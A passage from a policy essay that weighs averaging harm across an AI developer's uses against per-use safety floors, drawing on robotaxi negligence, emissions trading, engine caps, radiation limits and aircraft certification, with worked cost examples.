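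In a second hypothetical, affluent passengers ride in robotaxis that never kill their occupants, while the risk to pedestrians triples. If roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year die on American roads now, 21,000 would die under this arrangement, though total deaths would still fall by almost half. Those who could afford the ride would benefit, while pedestrians would bear the added risk without having agreed to it.

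Koopman (2024) bases one objection to averaging on negligence law. A driver is negligent if he takes less care than an ordinarily prudent person would in the same circumstances. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits someone, Koopman argues, the legal question is whether a human who drove that way would have been negligent, and statistics about the rest of the fleet are irrelevant. Courts don't excuse a surgeon for leaving a sponge inside a patient just because her other thousand operations went well. Mark Geistfeld's proposal would make fleet statistics relevant to many crashes, because a fleet's record could satisfy the manufacturer's duty to design safe software.

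An average can also hide a component that makes things worse. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this a "risk subsidy". For example, a carmaker might add automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then a self-driving feature that causes some. The car is still safer than average because most cars on the road lack such braking, but it would be safer with the self-driving feature switched off. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although their cars were reportedly much safer than the national fleet. A chatbot developer could do the same by adding a good crisis hotline prompt and then a memory feature that deepens unhealthy attachment.

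Koopman would instead require a vehicle to meet several standards, and doing well on one would not make up for failing another. The vehicle should be no worse than human drivers on average, should not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group of road users, and should avoid driving that would count as negligent in a human. Koopman doesn't demand perfection, and once cars have passed the test on average harm, he sees no reason to delay them for further improvement on that measure.

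Much of this argument concerns what the public will accept rather than what is right. The 30,000 people saved in the first hypothetical matter as much as the children, and going back to human drivers would kill them. The example also combines several things that people object to: the victims are children, the cars break the law, and the fault looks easy to fix. Most of us would want the company to fix the red-light problem and keep the cars. The case is harder when the remaining deaths fall on one group and nobody knows how to prevent them at a reasonable cost. Supporters of a limit on shifting risk have to acknowledge that, in such a case, it would sacrifice more people to protect fewer.

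### What a user can see

A minimum standard in every use also lets people rely on each product they choose. Someone who buys a kettle assumes that it won't electrocute her, and she is entitled to assume this without checking the manufacturer's other products. People approach AI products similarly. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, observes that people compare robotaxis with human drivers one ride at a time, rather than by statistical outcomes. A parent choosing a chatbot for her son also sees one product, and she knows little about the developer's others and has no reason to care about them.

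Under a per-use floor, a mother considering a product for her teenage son can infer from its being legally on sale that it meets at least the minimum for teenagers. Under an aggregate target she can infer very little, because the developer in the earlier example could comply even if the teenage rate were ten times the limit.

Publishing the harm rate for each use would partly address this concern, especially if schools, doctors and journalists read the figures on other people's behalf. But a parent may still learn of a rare, catastrophic failure only after it happens. Many people also don't choose the system that affects them. A job applicant can't choose the software that an employer uses to reject her, even if its maker publishes the error rate. A minimum standard would give her some protection that doesn't depend on her having a choice.

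Floors can mislead people too. If the law certifies a chatbot for homework help, a teenager may assume the chatbot is also safe to ask about an overdose. The reliance argument therefore supports floors for the foreseeable uses of a product, including those the developer didn't intend.

### When a floor keeps out something useful

The most serious objection to all these arguments is that a minimum standard can harm the people it is meant to protect. In a hypothetical rural district with no doctor on call at night, people who decide for themselves whether to seek help miss 10 of every 100 emergencies. An AI triage service would miss 3. If the law permits no more than 2, the service stays off the market, and 7 more emergencies in every 100 go unrecognized than if it were allowed.

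This objection doesn't depend on adding up benefits across people. Each resident faces more danger because of the floor, so each has a complaint that a contractualist must take seriously. Nobody would have a comparable complaint about allowing the service, unless keeping it out would bring a better service sooner. A floor set with no regard for what people would do without the product is hard to defend on its supporters' own grounds.

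Defenders of a minimum standard can respond by setting the floor relative to the alternative, as Koopman does when he compares driverless cars with human drivers. The law would ask whether each identifiable group is at least as safe with the product as without it, and the triage service would pass. On its own, this test is too easy to pass. A chatbot for lonely teenagers might pass because it is slightly better than having nobody to talk to, even if the developer could halve the remaining harm for a few thousand dollars. The negligence standard would also require reasonable precautions, just as a volunteer doctor in a remote village has to wash her hands even though her patients would be worse off without her.

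This kind of floor would require both that no group be worse off and that the developer take every reasonable precaution. It would allow more useful products than a fixed numerical limit would, but it would be harder to apply because the regulator would need to know what people would do without the product. For example, some teenagers who confide in a chatbot at night would otherwise have called a helpline or woken a parent, and others would have told no one.

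## The case for averaging with a limit on the worst use

Most supporters of averaging would still limit how dangerous a firm's worst product can be, and most supporters of minimum standards accept that total harm matters. Weisbach's safety trading could include a minimum standard, for example, and one of Koopman's tests for driverless cars covers average harm. The middle position combines the two by requiring a firm to meet an average across its uses and to keep each use within a looser limit.

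The backstop limit is deliberately loose. A limit of 5 missed emergencies in 100 would allow the rural triage service that missed 3, even though that service failed a floor of 2. It would still exclude a service that did no better than the residents' own judgment.

### A worked example

Imagine a developer whose model has three uses.

| Use | Sessions a month | Harms a month | Harms per million sessions | Cost of preventing one harm |
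|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 900 million | 900 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Companionship | 90 million | 900 | 10 | $3,000 |
| Medical triage | 10 million | 2,000 | 200 | $10,000 |

That makes 3,800 harms in a billion sessions, or 3.8 per million. If the law limits the average to 3 per million, the developer may cause 3,000 harms and must prevent the other 800. It prevents them in general questions, where doing so costs least, at $1,000 each or $0.8 million in total, and leaves triage at 200 per million.

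A per-use floor of 3 harms per million leads to very different spending. General questions already meet it. Companionship is allowed only 270 harms, so the developer must prevent 630 at $3,000 each, for $1.89 million. Triage is allowed only 30, so the developer must prevent 1,970 at $10,000 each, for $19.7 million. The total cost is $21.59 million, and 1,200 harms remain (900 + 270 + 30).

Comparing those two costs makes the floor look worse than it is, because the floor prevents more than three times as many harms. An aggregate target of 1.2 per million would also reduce total harms to 1,200. The developer would then prevent all 900 harms in general questions ($0.9 million), all 900 in companionship ($2.7 million) and 800 in triage ($8 million), for a total of $11.6 million, little more than half the cost of the floor. But triage would still cause 1,200 harms, or 120 per million, which is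 forty times the rate the floor allows.

The middle position might keep the average of 3 and add a backstop limit of 150 per million. Triage could then cause at most 1,500 harms, so the developer would have to prevent 500 there, for $5 million. To reach the average, it would have to prevent 300 more, which it would do in general questions for $0.3 million, bringing the total to $5.3 million.

| Rule | Harms left: general | Companionship | Triage | Total | Monthly cost |
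|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 3 | 100 | 900 | 2,000 | 3,000 | $0.8 million |
| Floor of 3 in every use | 900 | 270 | 30 | 1,200 | $21.59 million |
| Average of 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | $11.6 million |
| Average of 3, backstop limit of 150 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 3,000 | $5.3 million |

The backstop limit costs $4.5 million more than the plain average and doesn't reduce the total number of harms. It only moves 500 harms from triage to general questions. Someone who cares only about the total will call this a waste. If the developer spent the same $5.3 million wherever it prevented the most harm, 1,830 harms would remain instead of 3,000. A defender of the limit has to argue that it matters who bears the risk. Under the plain average, the developer makes its safest use nine times safer and does nothing for triage patients, who face by far the greatest danger.

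The regulator can choose how much to pay for this. Tightening the limit from 200 to 120 costs $0.9 million for every 10 points and leaves the total at 3,000. At 120, the work on triage alone is enough to meet the average. Below 120, each further 10 points costs $1 million and prevents 100 more harms, so the limit also lowers the total.

The example assumes that all harms are equally serious and that each harm within a use costs the same to prevent. In practice, the last few would probably cost far more, and no developer could eliminate harm from general questions. If no known method could prevent more than 80% of triage harms, a floor of 3 would force the developer to withdraw the service because it requires a 98.5% cut, while the backstop limit requires only 25%. The example also assumes that work on one use doesn't improve another, that the developer can't lower its average by adding harmless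 sessions, and that everyone can count rare harms accurately.

### Zones, minimums and ratios

Economists have studied similar limits since the 1970s. An ordinary emission permit is simple, but it does not control where the pollution falls (Tietenberg, *Tradeable Permits when location matters*). To control location completely, a regulator would need a separate permit market for each place where it monitors the air, and a polluter would have to buy permits in every market its smoke reached. In Weisbach's example with thirty groups of victims, each polluter would need thirty kinds of permit. Because of this complexity, which Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982) considered the scheme's main problem, regulators have looked for less precise methods.

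A *trading zone* lets polluters trade only with others whose pollution has similar effects. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses zones to control gases that drift across state lines and form smog and soot. Its 2021 amendments covered 21 states and put 12 of them in a separate zone because their pollution was pushing downwind states over legal air quality limits.

Narrow zones give a developer few chances to offset harms in one use with reductions in another. If the law in the worked example let the developer average companionship with triage, but not with general questions, a standard of 3 per million would allow 300 harms in that zone. The developer would prevent all 900 companionship harms and 1,700 triage harms, for $19.7 million. Total harm would again be 1,200. Reaching that total costs $11.6 million when all three uses are averaged together and $21.59 million when each is regulated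 separately. Limiting averaging to this zone therefore loses about four-fifths of the savings, although it brings triage down to 30 per million. Harms also cross zone boundaries, as when wind carries pollution from one zone to another or people ask general chatbots medical questions.

Another approach is to set a minimum that no trade may breach. In the early 1980s, Krupnick and Oates proposed letting polluters trade freely as long as the air stayed within the legal standard at every monitoring point. They showed that this could meet the standards at the lowest total cost of control. But somebody has to check each trade, because a sale between two factories can affect air quality many miles away.

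Nash and Revesz (2001), in *Markets and Geography*, proposed a website to check pollution trades. A buyer and seller would enter their trade, a computer model of the atmosphere would predict its effect across the region, and the site would reject the trade if it would break an air standard anywhere. Weisbach reports that they also suggested permitting a trade only if no place ended up with more pollution than it had before the market opened.

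Weisbach objects that approving trades one at a time takes analysis and may leave few trades. The result can also depend on who applies first. If a town has 44 units of pollution and a limit of 50, and two proposed trades would each add 4, only the first applicant gets approval. *Assessment of Tradable Permits for Air Pollution* (2024) also predicts high transaction costs and little trading where location matters, though good design can reduce the problem.

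The objection about delay is weaker when one AI developer averages across its own uses, since it has no trades to submit. A regulator could check each use at the end of the year. A rule against worsening any use would need more frequent checks, because a model update can improve coding and worsen medical advice on the same day.

That rule would also do little for people whose situation is already bad. In the worked example, the plain average of 3 satisfies it, because triage stays at 200 per million and no use gets worse. The rule could not protect people affected by new uses, which have no earlier record to compare against. A developer that had already made its companionship product safe could not let it become even slightly less safe, while a careless rival could continue as before.

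With *trading ratios*, a polluter whose emissions do more damage must buy more than one credit for each unit. Regulators have used ratios for nitrogen in Long Island Sound and salt in Australia's Hunter River. A complete system needs a ratio for every pair of polluters, which takes a lot of information. Polluters must also trade in pairs instead of through a central market, though economists have suggested simplifications.

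A ratio makes it more expensive to concentrate harm in one use, but it doesn't cap that harm. If an AI rule counted one triage harm as five harms in general questions, the developer in the example would still start with general questions, because preventing five harms there costs $5,000 and preventing one in triage costs $10,000. The developer would start with triage only if the ratio exceeded ten, and a regulator that didn't know the developer's costs couldn't work out that number. A ceiling on each use guarantees a limit on the harm there even if the regulator doesn't know those costs.

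### A ceiling on each engine

American rules for new truck and bus engines contain such a ceiling. Manufacturers divide their engines into families of similar design and declare an emission limit for each family. That limit becomes the legal standard when officials test the family's engines, and it also counts toward the manufacturer's average. Under *Generating and calculating emission credits*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), a family with a limit below the general standard earns credits, and a family with a limit above it uses them up.

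For nitrogen oxides, which form smog, the general standard from model year 2027 is 35 milligrams per horsepower-hour of work the engine does. eCFR's *Criteria pollutant emission standards* bars a manufacturer from declaring a limit above 65 for any engine family, or above 50 from model year 2031. If all the engines do the same work over their lives, a manufacturer can balance one engine at 65 with two at 20, since the three average 35. It can't sell one at 80, however clean the others are. The same rule permits no averaging for soot, hydrocarbons or carbon monoxide, so a regulator can allow averaging for some harms and refuse it for others.

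EPA's stated reason for the caps in 2023 was to ensure that manufacturers put up-to-date emission controls on the vast majority of new engines. The caps were not meant to protect a particular neighborhood, and trucks move from place to place. The engine rule is therefore a good example of how a backstop limit works, but weak evidence that such a limit protects the people at greatest risk.

The rule also shows how a limit comes under pressure. In July 2026 EPA asked for comments on raising the cap to 200, roughly the standard for engines already on sale. One manufacturer had said this would help it for up to two model years. A manufacturer could keep selling its old design if it balanced each engine at 200 with eleven at 20. The environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and seven other organizations objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance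 Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), pointing out that the engine makers' own trade association had earlier asked for a cap no higher than 100, partly because it worried about unfair competition.

Exceptions can weaken a cap without changing the number. Manufacturers may already build up to 5% of their engines to the older standard for three years if they have credits to cover the extra pollution. The July proposal would drop the credit requirement for some of the heaviest engines. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) would also let manufacturers that pay a penalty temporarily sell some engines that miss the standard, which the agency says would prevent supply disruptions. FleetOwner's *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* puts the proposed penalty at just under $7,000 for an engine at 200 and $5,000 for one at 90.

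EPA says the whole package would keep almost 90% of the pollution cuts it originally projected for 2055. NRDC and its allies expect far more pollution. They cite a projection by the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the eight groups, that two of the changes would put more than a third of heavy-duty diesel engines sold from 2027 to 2032 at or above the current cap of 65. The projection is only illustrative because it assumes that manufacturers use their credits to sell engines right at the cap, but the averaging rule gives a firm with spare credits no reason to stay well below it. *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026) reports that truck operators were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November.

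### Radiation doses and aircraft failures

Radiation protection rules require employers to keep doses as low as they reasonably can, taking cost into account, even when every worker is already within the legal limit. Planners often compare ways of doing a job by the total dose to everyone involved. They can add doses because they assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold.

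Each person's radiation dose also has a limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries draw on, recommended in 2007 that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any single year. For members of the public, it recommended a limit of 1 millisievert a year. The workers' limit combines an average with a cap, since lower doses in other years can offset a year above 20 millisieverts, but not one above 50.

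Minimizing the total dose can conflict with limiting each person's dose. Suppose one expert welder could finish a repair inside a nuclear plant with a dose of 60 millisieverts, while four less experienced welders would take longer and receive 20 each, or 80 in total. Sending the expert would keep the total lower but exceed the individual limit of 50, so the plant sends the four. On the usual estimate that 1,000 millisieverts add about 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer, the extra 20 millisieverts carry about a one-in-a-thousand chance of one more death. Regulators accept that added risk to avoid putting so much risk on one person.

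A radiation dose limit covers a worker's total exposure across jobs, while a backstop limit on an AI use caps only the rate in that use. Someone who relied on three risky AI products could therefore face a high combined risk even if each product complied. The dose limits also exclude patients, largely because patients benefit from their own scans. This matters for AI triage, where the person at risk is usually the one who wants the service.

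Aircraft certification sets a limit on total risk and divides it among possible failures. When regulators developed the approach, serious accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, such as a total loss of flight controls, and gave each an equal share of the risk, which set the limit for each at about one in a billion per flight hour.

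A manufacturer generally can't exceed this limit for one failure condition by doing better on the rest. If one condition had a probability of 50 in a billion and the other 99 had 0.5 in a billion each, the design would fail even though the total, 99.5 in a billion, would be within the overall budget of 100. Regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. This protects passengers when the probability estimates are wrong.

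Dividing the AI developer's overall budget of 3,000 harms the same way would limit each of its three uses to 1,000, which for triage is 100 per million. The other two uses already comply, so the developer would prevent 1,000 triage harms for $10 million, and 2,800 harms would remain. But the limits depend on how the law counts uses. If it treated adult and infant triage as separate, each of the four uses would be limited to 750 harms, and triage as a whole could cause 1,500 instead of 1,000.

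### Setting the limit

The aircraft figure is based on a round number that regulators assumed, and any limit for AI would need a similar judgment. This is a problem for the middle position, because part of the case for averaging is that officials don't know what safety costs in each use. An official choosing between limits of 150 and 100 for triage needs some idea of that cost, and of what patients would do if the service closed. A loose limit reduces the damage from a wrong guess but gives less protection.

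Copying the engine rule wouldn't solve the problem. Its cap of 65 is a little under twice the standard of 35. With an average standard of 3 per million, a cap in the same proportion would limit each AI use to about 5.6 per million. Meeting that cap would cost the developer $20.6 million, almost as much as meeting a per-use floor of 3. A single cap suits engines because they do similar jobs with similar technology. Triage is initially 200 times as dangerous as general questions, so a single cap for AI would be either very expensive or irrelevant to most uses. Separate caps would work better, but the regulator would have to decide how much danger to accept in each use, which is much of the work that a per-use floor requires.

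Someone also has to decide which limit applies to which risk, and the firm often makes the first assessment. Boeing rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's automatic trim system as less than catastrophic, so the system could rely on a single sensor. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A developer could similarly avoid the triage limit by classifying medical conversations as general questions.

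A limit that is too lax may do harm. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modeled a company that builds a general AI model and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Both spend money on safety and share the revenue. If the law sets a weak minimum for the specialists alone, the company can spend less on safety because it knows the specialists will have to make up the difference. The finished product can then be less safe than with no rule. In one of their numerical examples, this happened in two uses out of three. Setting minimums for both the company and the specialists avoided the problem.

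This result comes from game theory, not observation, and the model has a minimum but no limit on average harm. But backstop limits are weak by design, and many AI products combine one firm's model with another firm's application. The result is therefore a reason for a regulator to hold the general developer responsible for average harm across everything built on its system, rather than leave safety to the firms that sell each use.

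## What flexibility saved in pollution control

The imaginary developer with three uses could keep total harm at the same level as under a per-use floor for little more than half the cost, but those costs are invented. Real figures come from three American programs: plant bubbles, the phase-out of leaded gasoline and fleet averages for cars. A fair test of whether averaging provides the same protection for less money would compare the cost of meeting the same limit with and without flexibility. Many of the published figures don't come from a clean comparison of this kind.

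### The bubble in court

The Clean Air Act requires a new or modified "source" to meet strict standards based on the best available technology. In 1975 the EPA decided that a source could be a whole plant. A company could then modify one furnace without meeting those standards, as long as it offset any increase in emissions with cuts elsewhere on the site. The Sierra Club sued because it thought the rule too lax, and the smelting company ASARCO sued because it thought it too narrow.

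In ASARCO v. EPA (1978), a federal appeals court struck the rule down. The statute defined a source as "any building, structure, facility, or installation", and the judges held that EPA couldn't treat a combination of these as one source. They also thought the bubble would defeat the law's purpose, because Congress wanted the air to improve as companies replaced old equipment and a bubble only kept it from getting worse.

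EPA tried again in December 1979 with a policy for existing equipment, which the ruling hadn't covered. State plans set limits for individual stacks and vents, and a company could now propose a different mix of limits if the plant's total emissions didn't rise. At its steelworks in Middletown, Ohio, Armco paved roads and sprayed storage piles to keep dust down instead of adding costlier controls to its steelmaking equipment.

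The dispute over new equipment reached the Supreme Court in Chevron v. NRDC (1984). EPA had let states treat a whole plant as one source even where the air failed federal standards. It argued that strict rules for every new piece of equipment discouraged companies from replacing old, dirty machines, so a bubble might clean the air sooner. The justices ruled 6-0 for EPA, holding that the statute left the meaning of "source" open and that the agency's reading was reasonable. They didn't decide whether EPA was right about the air.

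A policy statement in December 1986 set common terms for bubbles and related forms of trading. Where the air was still unhealthy and the state had no approved plan to fix it, a bubble had to cut the plant's remaining emissions by at least 20%, so companies there had to give up part of their savings in exchange for the flexibility.

Chevron held that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that principle in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) but left the ruling on bubbles in place. Courts would no longer defer to an agency that read an aggregate target into a vague AI law, so Congress would be wise to authorize averaging expressly.

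### Thousands of trades, few of them between firms

The economists Robert Hahn and Gordon Hester counted the results in *Where Did All the Markets Go?* (1989). Their largest category was *netting*, which lets a company modify a plant without the strict review for new equipment if it cuts emissions elsewhere at the same plant. They used *offsets* to mean the emission reductions a company had to secure before building or expanding a large plant in an area with unhealthy air.

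| Method | Trades inside one firm | Trades between firms | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting | 5,000 to 12,000 | None | $525 million to $12.3 billion |
| Offsets | 1,800 | 200 | No estimate |
| Bubbles | 129 | 2 | $435 million |
| Banking | Fewer than 100 | Fewer than 20 | Small |

Almost all the activity took place inside firms. Netting was always internal because it applies to a single plant. Bubbles could include a second company, but only two of 131 did. A firm that wanted to buy a reduction had to find a seller, agree on a price and persuade state officials, and often EPA, that the trade wouldn't harm air quality. A company that sold its surplus reductions might need them later to expand, and one that banked them couldn't be sure the state would honor them in full. A manager moving reductions between two stacks at the same plant avoided most of these problems.

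Hahn and Hester judged the effect on air quality to be insignificant, which would mean the savings came with almost no loss of protection. But the netting figure may include savings from weaker protection, because netting required only that a plant's total emissions not rise significantly. Suppose a company replaces a machine that emits 100 tons a year, and the strict standard would limit the new machine to 20. If the company lets the new machine emit 100 tons and cuts 80 elsewhere in the plant, the plant's total still falls by 80, and any savings come from flexibility. Under netting, though, the company could install the same new machine, cut nothing else and save money by avoiding the 80-ton reduction. The plant would then emit 80 tons a year more than under the strict standard, unless that standard would have led the company to keep the old machine running, as EPA feared.

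The savings were also smaller than economists had hoped. In Tom Tietenberg's 1985 survey of computer simulations, conventional rules for particulates in the lower Delaware Valley cost 22 times as much as the cheapest way to reach the same air quality, while those for sulfates in Los Angeles cost only 7% more. The simulations assumed that every worthwhile trade would happen, but the range of results still shows how much the gain depends on the pollutant, the place and the rules already in force.

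### Lead in gasoline

Trading between firms worked much better for lead, which refiners added to gasoline to raise its octane rating. From November 1982, EPA limited most refineries to an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline. It cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. Refineries could trade their allowances, and during 1985 they could also bank unused ones to use or sell until the end of 1987. After that, every refinery had to meet the 0.1-gram limit without traded or banked allowances.

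For example, a refinery that made 100 million gallons of gasoline in early 1985 with 0.8 grams of lead per gallon was 0.3 grams per gallon below the limit and could bank 30 million grams. In 1986 it could use those grams to make 75 million gallons at 0.5 grams per gallon instead of 0.1. The banked lead still reached the air, but a year or so later than the law would otherwise have allowed, and the refinery gained time to install new equipment.

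More than half of refineries traded with others in 1985. EPA forecast that the program would save about $250 million a year, or roughly 20% of what the same phase-out would cost without banking, but that doesn't show what refiners actually saved. *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (2003), by Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell, found evidence in refineries' investments that trading had shifted work to low-cost refineries, as intended. The gap between low-cost and high-cost refineries in adopting a process that raises octane without lead was wider when refineries could trade than when each had to meet its own limit.

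Lead trading had several advantages over the bubble program. Refineries had very different equipment, so the cost of doing without lead varied. They already reported how much lead they used, and a gram of lead was the same additive at every refinery. They could trade without asking an official to approve each sale. The program was also temporary, and its final limit on lead in each leaded gallon was more than 90% below the 1982 limit.

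### Averaging a fleet

Congress began fleet averaging for cars in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. It required each manufacturer's new passenger cars to average 18 miles per gallon in model year 1978 and 27.5 by 1985. The calculation averages the fuel each car uses per mile, not the miles per gallon. A carmaker that sells one car at 20 miles per gallon and one at 60 gets an average of 30, because driving each car 60 miles takes four gallons in total. The simple average of 40 would overstate the benefit of the efficient car.

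A single target for every fleet was easiest for makers of small cars to meet and gave others a reason to shrink their vehicles. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025), the early standards led to smaller, lighter cars and more injuries and deaths among their occupants. A law passed in 2007 required targets based on a vehicle attribute, and regulators chose *footprint*, the area between the wheels. A manufacturer's required average now depends on the sizes of the vehicles it sells, so it gains much less by selling smaller ones.

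Manufacturers could already carry credits from one year to another. The same law required the government to let them also transfer credits between their car and truck fleets, within limits. It allowed the government, but did not require it, to let them trade credits with other companies.

In 2003, before trading was legal, the Congressional Budget Office estimated its value by comparing three ways to cut gasoline use by 10% once the new rules had affected every car on the road. Higher fuel-economy standards would cost $3.6 billion a year without trading and $3.0 billion with it. A gasoline tax of 46 cents a gallon would cost $2.9 billion. Trading would save about a sixth of the cost, and the tax would save only slightly more.

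The tax looks far better over a shorter period. Valerie Karplus and colleagues at MIT estimated in 2013 that a fuel-economy standard would cost at least six to fourteen times as much as a tax that saved the same total amount of gasoline through 2050. Much of the difference probably comes from timing. A standard affects only new cars, and most drivers take years to replace theirs, while a tax gives everyone an immediate reason to drive less. A standard also makes each mile cheaper, so people may drive more.

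The AI counterpart of a fuel tax would be a fee for each harm. It would give the developer a reason to reduce both the number of risky sessions and the risk in each, and to spend on safety wherever a dollar prevented the most harm. A limit on the average harm rate provides only some of these incentives. But a government can measure gallons of fuel far more easily than it can count the people a chatbot has harmed, and a fee wouldn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

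### The 2026 rollback

The American government is now dismantling much of this system. In February 2026, the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and their averaging, banking and trading provisions (EPA, 2026). The repeal did not affect the fuel-economy standards, which are a separate program under a different law.

NHTSA had proposed its own changes to that program in December 2025. Besides lowering the standards, the proposal would end trading between manufacturers from model year 2028, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* (2025). Companies could still move credits between their own fleets and from year to year, as PolicyRisk's *Government Ditches EV Dreams for Crappier Gas Mileage by 2031* notes, so the proposal kept averaging within each firm.

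NHTSA acknowledged that trading was meant to lower the cost of the standards, but objected that it had produced a windfall for companies that make only electric vehicles. Other carmakers paid these companies for credits with money that could have gone into improving their own gasoline cars. The agency also complained that earlier rules had included electric vehicles, with their "enormous fuel economy values", in the baseline for future standards, which made those standards harder for gasoline fleets to meet.

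The complaint that buying credits diverts money from investment is weak, because a carmaker that pays $50 million for credits instead of spending $80 million to improve its own engines has $30 million more to invest. The seller's windfall is what the buyer pays for the cheaper reduction. The values that the credit formula assigns to electric vehicles are a more serious problem. If the formula exaggerates how much fuel an electric car saves, the credits allow the buyer's cars to burn more additional gasoline than the seller's cars saved.

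An AI market could produce a similar windfall. A company that sells only a coding assistant might have a very low harm rate without spending much on safety. If it could sell its surplus credits to the maker of a companionship chatbot, the chatbot would stay as dangerous as before. The credits would fail the test of additionality because the payment would reward the seller for being in a safer business.

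NHTSA's administrator signed the final rule on September 25, 2026. The official summary of NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) mentions changes to "vehicle classification and other compliance pathways" but not trading, so it doesn't settle whether the market closes in 2028. The proposal isn't a reliable guide either, because the agency changed other parts of it. For example, the agency had planned to reclassify cars and light trucks from model year 2028, but ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026) gives 2030 as the starting date.

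Even if trading remains legal, carmakers have much less reason to buy credits. The final standards are far easier to meet, and Congress had already cut the maximum penalty for missing the standards to zero in July 2025. Before the new rule, NHTSA had also stopped issuing the letters that companies needed to complete credit sales, and the electric-truck maker Rivian put its lost revenue at $100 million, as Electrek (2025) reported. A firm that invests in safety because it expects to sell the surplus is relying on the government to keep the market open.

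Most public argument has been about the limits. In Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026), the Environmental Defense Fund objects that drivers will spend an average of $1,600 more on gasoline, a figure from NHTSA's own analysis. The main industry group called the change "an appropriate course correction". The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Guts Mile-Per-Gallon Auto Rule* (2026) argues that the rule is illegal because the law requires standards at the "maximum feasible" level. Environmental groups are preparing to challenge it in court, according to Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions*.

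### The limit and the flexibility

A government can make compliance cheaper by requiring less, as the new rule does. The Transportation Department says the rule will lower the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300, but it also lowers the expected fleet average for 2031 from 50.4 miles per gallon to 34.9. Taken at face value, that means 44% more fuel for each mile driven. Because the saving comes with so much more fuel use, it is not evidence for or against averaging.

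Cutting the lead limit from 1.1 grams to 0.1 reduced the lead in gasoline, and trading lowered the cost of the reduction. In *Capping Carbon* (2009), David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, criticizes the common claim that cap-and-trade programs reduce pollution "automatically". He argues that setting the cap properly matters more to environmental protection than the decision to allow trades.

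Driesen also found that regulators often set the cap by asking what the industry could achieve with technology the regulators had already identified. Supporters of trading usually say it avoids that kind of inquiry, which is slow and invites lawsuits. An AI regulator could avoid the inquiry by basing its cap on how much harm it considers acceptable, but it would then have to defend the cap without knowing whether developers could meet it. If it based the cap on what developers could achieve, it would depend on them for much of the evidence, and they would have reason to understate what they could do.

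Flexibility can still improve protection if the government uses the savings to tighten the limit. In the earlier example of High and Low, the money that removed 100 units of pollution under an equal split would remove about 115 with trading. Companies may also resist a strict limit less when they can choose how to meet it. Whether the public benefits depends on how strict a limit the government sets, because a firm has no reason to volunteer a tighter one.

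### How much AI developers could save

The savings from averaging depend heavily on how much costs differ. High's costs rose three times as fast as Low's, and trading saved 25%. It would have saved 4% if High's costs had risen one and a half times as fast, and 67% if they had risen ten times as fast.

The history of the bubble is encouraging in that most of the trades Hahn and Hester counted took place inside firms, as an AI developer's averaging across its own uses would. But pollution data can't show whether preventing a harm in medical triage costs ten times as much as preventing one in companionship chat, or about the same.

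AI developers' published safety results don't settle this either. When OpenAI reported its improvements in conversations about suicide and self-harm, it didn't give the cost of the work or what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Cost per use may also be hard to define. If one round of training makes a model better at recognizing distress in companionship chat, medical questions and homework help, its cost can be divided among the three uses in many ways. Training like this weakens the case for averaging, because the developer doesn't have to choose which users to protect.

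Other safety measures apply to only one use, such as an alert to a teenager's parents or a doctor's review of triage advice. For those, a regulator could ask developers what each measure costs and how many harms it prevents. Michael Maloney and Bruce Yandle had such data for pollution from hundreds of sources at the chemical company DuPont's American plants. According to Tietenberg's survey, they found that requiring the same percentage cut everywhere cost about four times as much as the cheapest way to achieve the same total reduction. No AI developer appears to have published figures that would allow a similar calculation.

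## Whether pollution trading created hot spots

Trading saves money by letting pollution continue where it is most expensive to remove. Critics say those places are too often poor neighborhoods beside refineries and power plants. Researchers have checked this for several markets, most of them in California. Their findings depend on the pollutant, how they trace it, and what they assume would have happened without trading.

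### How a trade can add to the damage

A trade can do harm even if total pollution stays the same. In the earlier example of High and Low, trading let High emit 75 units and Low 25, instead of 50 each, and saved $1,275. Now suppose that High is in a crowded city, where each unit does $100 of damage, and Low is in open country, where each does $40. At 50 units each, the damage is $7,000. After the trades, it is $8,500. Moving 25 units to a place where each does $60 more damage adds $1,500, which is more than the trades saved.

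High buys too many permits because a permit costs the same wherever its owner uses it. But if Low is the plant in the city, the same trades cut the damage from $7,000 to $5,500. So trading adds to the damage when the plants that are expensive to clean up are those whose pollution hurts most, and reduces it when their pollution hurts least. A rule that counted harms directly, as an AI rule might, would avoid this problem if it weighed the harms correctly, though it could still concentrate them on a few people.

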